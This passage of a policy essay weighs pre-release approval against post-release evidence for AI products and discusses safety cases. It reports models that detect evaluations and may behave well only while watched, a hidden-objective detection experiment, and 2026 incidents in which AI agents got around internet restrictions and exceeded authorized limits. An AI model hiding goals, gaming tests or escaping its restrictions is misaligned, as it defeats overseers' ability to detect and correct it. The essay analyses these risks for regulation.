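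This gives the developer a reason to produce the evidence. Before approval, the company loses sales until it finishes the study. After release, it earns money whether or not it finishes, as the late confirmatory trials show, and users who rely on the product may oppose its removal. The developer also knows the most about the model and profits from it, so it seems fair for the developer to bear the burden of uncertainty.

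One objection is that delay also harms people, who go without a useful product while the regulator decides. This harm attracts less attention than the harm done by a product on sale. Approval is also easier to define for a drug, which has a stated use and dose, than for a model that may give legal advice in one conversation and emotional support in the next.

Even strict drug approval misses some harms. Regulators can demand strong evidence and still approve many drugs after six months of follow-up, then add warnings to a third of them. For AI, "safe before sale" could reasonably mean that developers had tested for sudden and severe harms, but not that they had observed the effects of three years' use.

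### Making later evidence a condition of release

Rules could require evidence both before and after release, with the earlier evidence determining what the later evidence must include. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal partly does this by calling for evaluation throughout a model's life. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute's later research found evaluations useful but unable to establish on their own that products built on these models are safe. Rao and colleagues argue that findings from real use should in turn improve the tests that developers run before the next release.

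METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that AI developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. But an evaluation after deployment may only repeat a capability test on a newer model, which would reveal nothing about the users.

A stronger version would resemble accelerated approval. A developer of a companion chatbot might show before release that it responds safely to people in crisis, then get permission to sell it for two years. During that time, the developer would have to give a randomly chosen control group a less personal version and measure loneliness in both groups. Permission would lapse if the developer did not deliver the results. The history of confirmatory trials suggests that the study should start before general release and that missing the deadline should have an automatic consequence.

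This arrangement is the most convincing of the three for harms that are gradual and reversible, because it gets useful products to people while still requiring someone to look for the harm. Its main weakness is that AI models change often. No study would finish if every update restarted the two-year period, but if updates never restarted it, the results might describe a product that no longer existed. A regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to need new evidence.

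### Failures that give no usable feedback

All of these arrangements assume that people can notice a failure and recover from it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this will stop being true once a system is capable enough to kill everyone. Developers would then have to align it correctly on the first critical try, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake. The scenarios of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues lead to a similar problem more slowly, because people might lose the power to correct a failure before they understand it.

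A failure might also be hidden. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and relay the concern that a model could cooperate while watched and pursue other goals when unlikely to be caught. Some releases also cannot be reversed. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, so monitoring might reveal a danger that the developer can no longer remove.

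The usual reply is that short tests before release would also miss these failures. For example, a model that recognizes tests would be most likely to behave well during them. Real use is more varied and might expose such a model sooner.

That reply is correct about the limits of testing, but it doesn't make release safer. If neither method can detect a failure, a developer has no good evidence that the failure is absent, and release exposes more people than testing does while the developer finds out. The argument for restraint is therefore strongest where the possible harm is irreversible, even though tests are weak there too.

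Researchers may be able to learn something about a real failure before it happens. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try but denied that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. One experiment that Rao and colleagues describe tested whether several teams could detect a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately given a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. This shows that a company's own investigators might find something that outside monitors could not. It is less clear how far the result applies to an objective that nobody planted.

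### What changed between August and October 2026

In the agent incidents of 2026, AI agents caused harm during training and testing. This weakened the assumption, behind both gradual release and approval before sale, that the danger begins when the public gets access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI tightened its restrictions on network access and permissions, began rewriting its safety rules and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

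Both companies then called for outside checks. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

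In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

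With these decisions, OpenAI moved some way from learning through release towards requiring evidence first, and began to require that evidence at the training stage rather than at release. But OpenAI itself judges whether it is "confident". Other industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If OpenAI had to publish one before continuing training, outsiders could examine each step of the argument, such as the claim that an agent cannot reach the internet and the tests that support it.

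A safety case is easier to write for the risk that an agent escapes than for a failure that develops slowly. Engineers can test a restricted network in an afternoon by trying to break out of it. A developer claiming that a companion chatbot will not make people lonelier over three years would have no finished study to cite. An honest developer would therefore have to state in the safety case what evidence it would collect after release and what result would make it withdraw the product.
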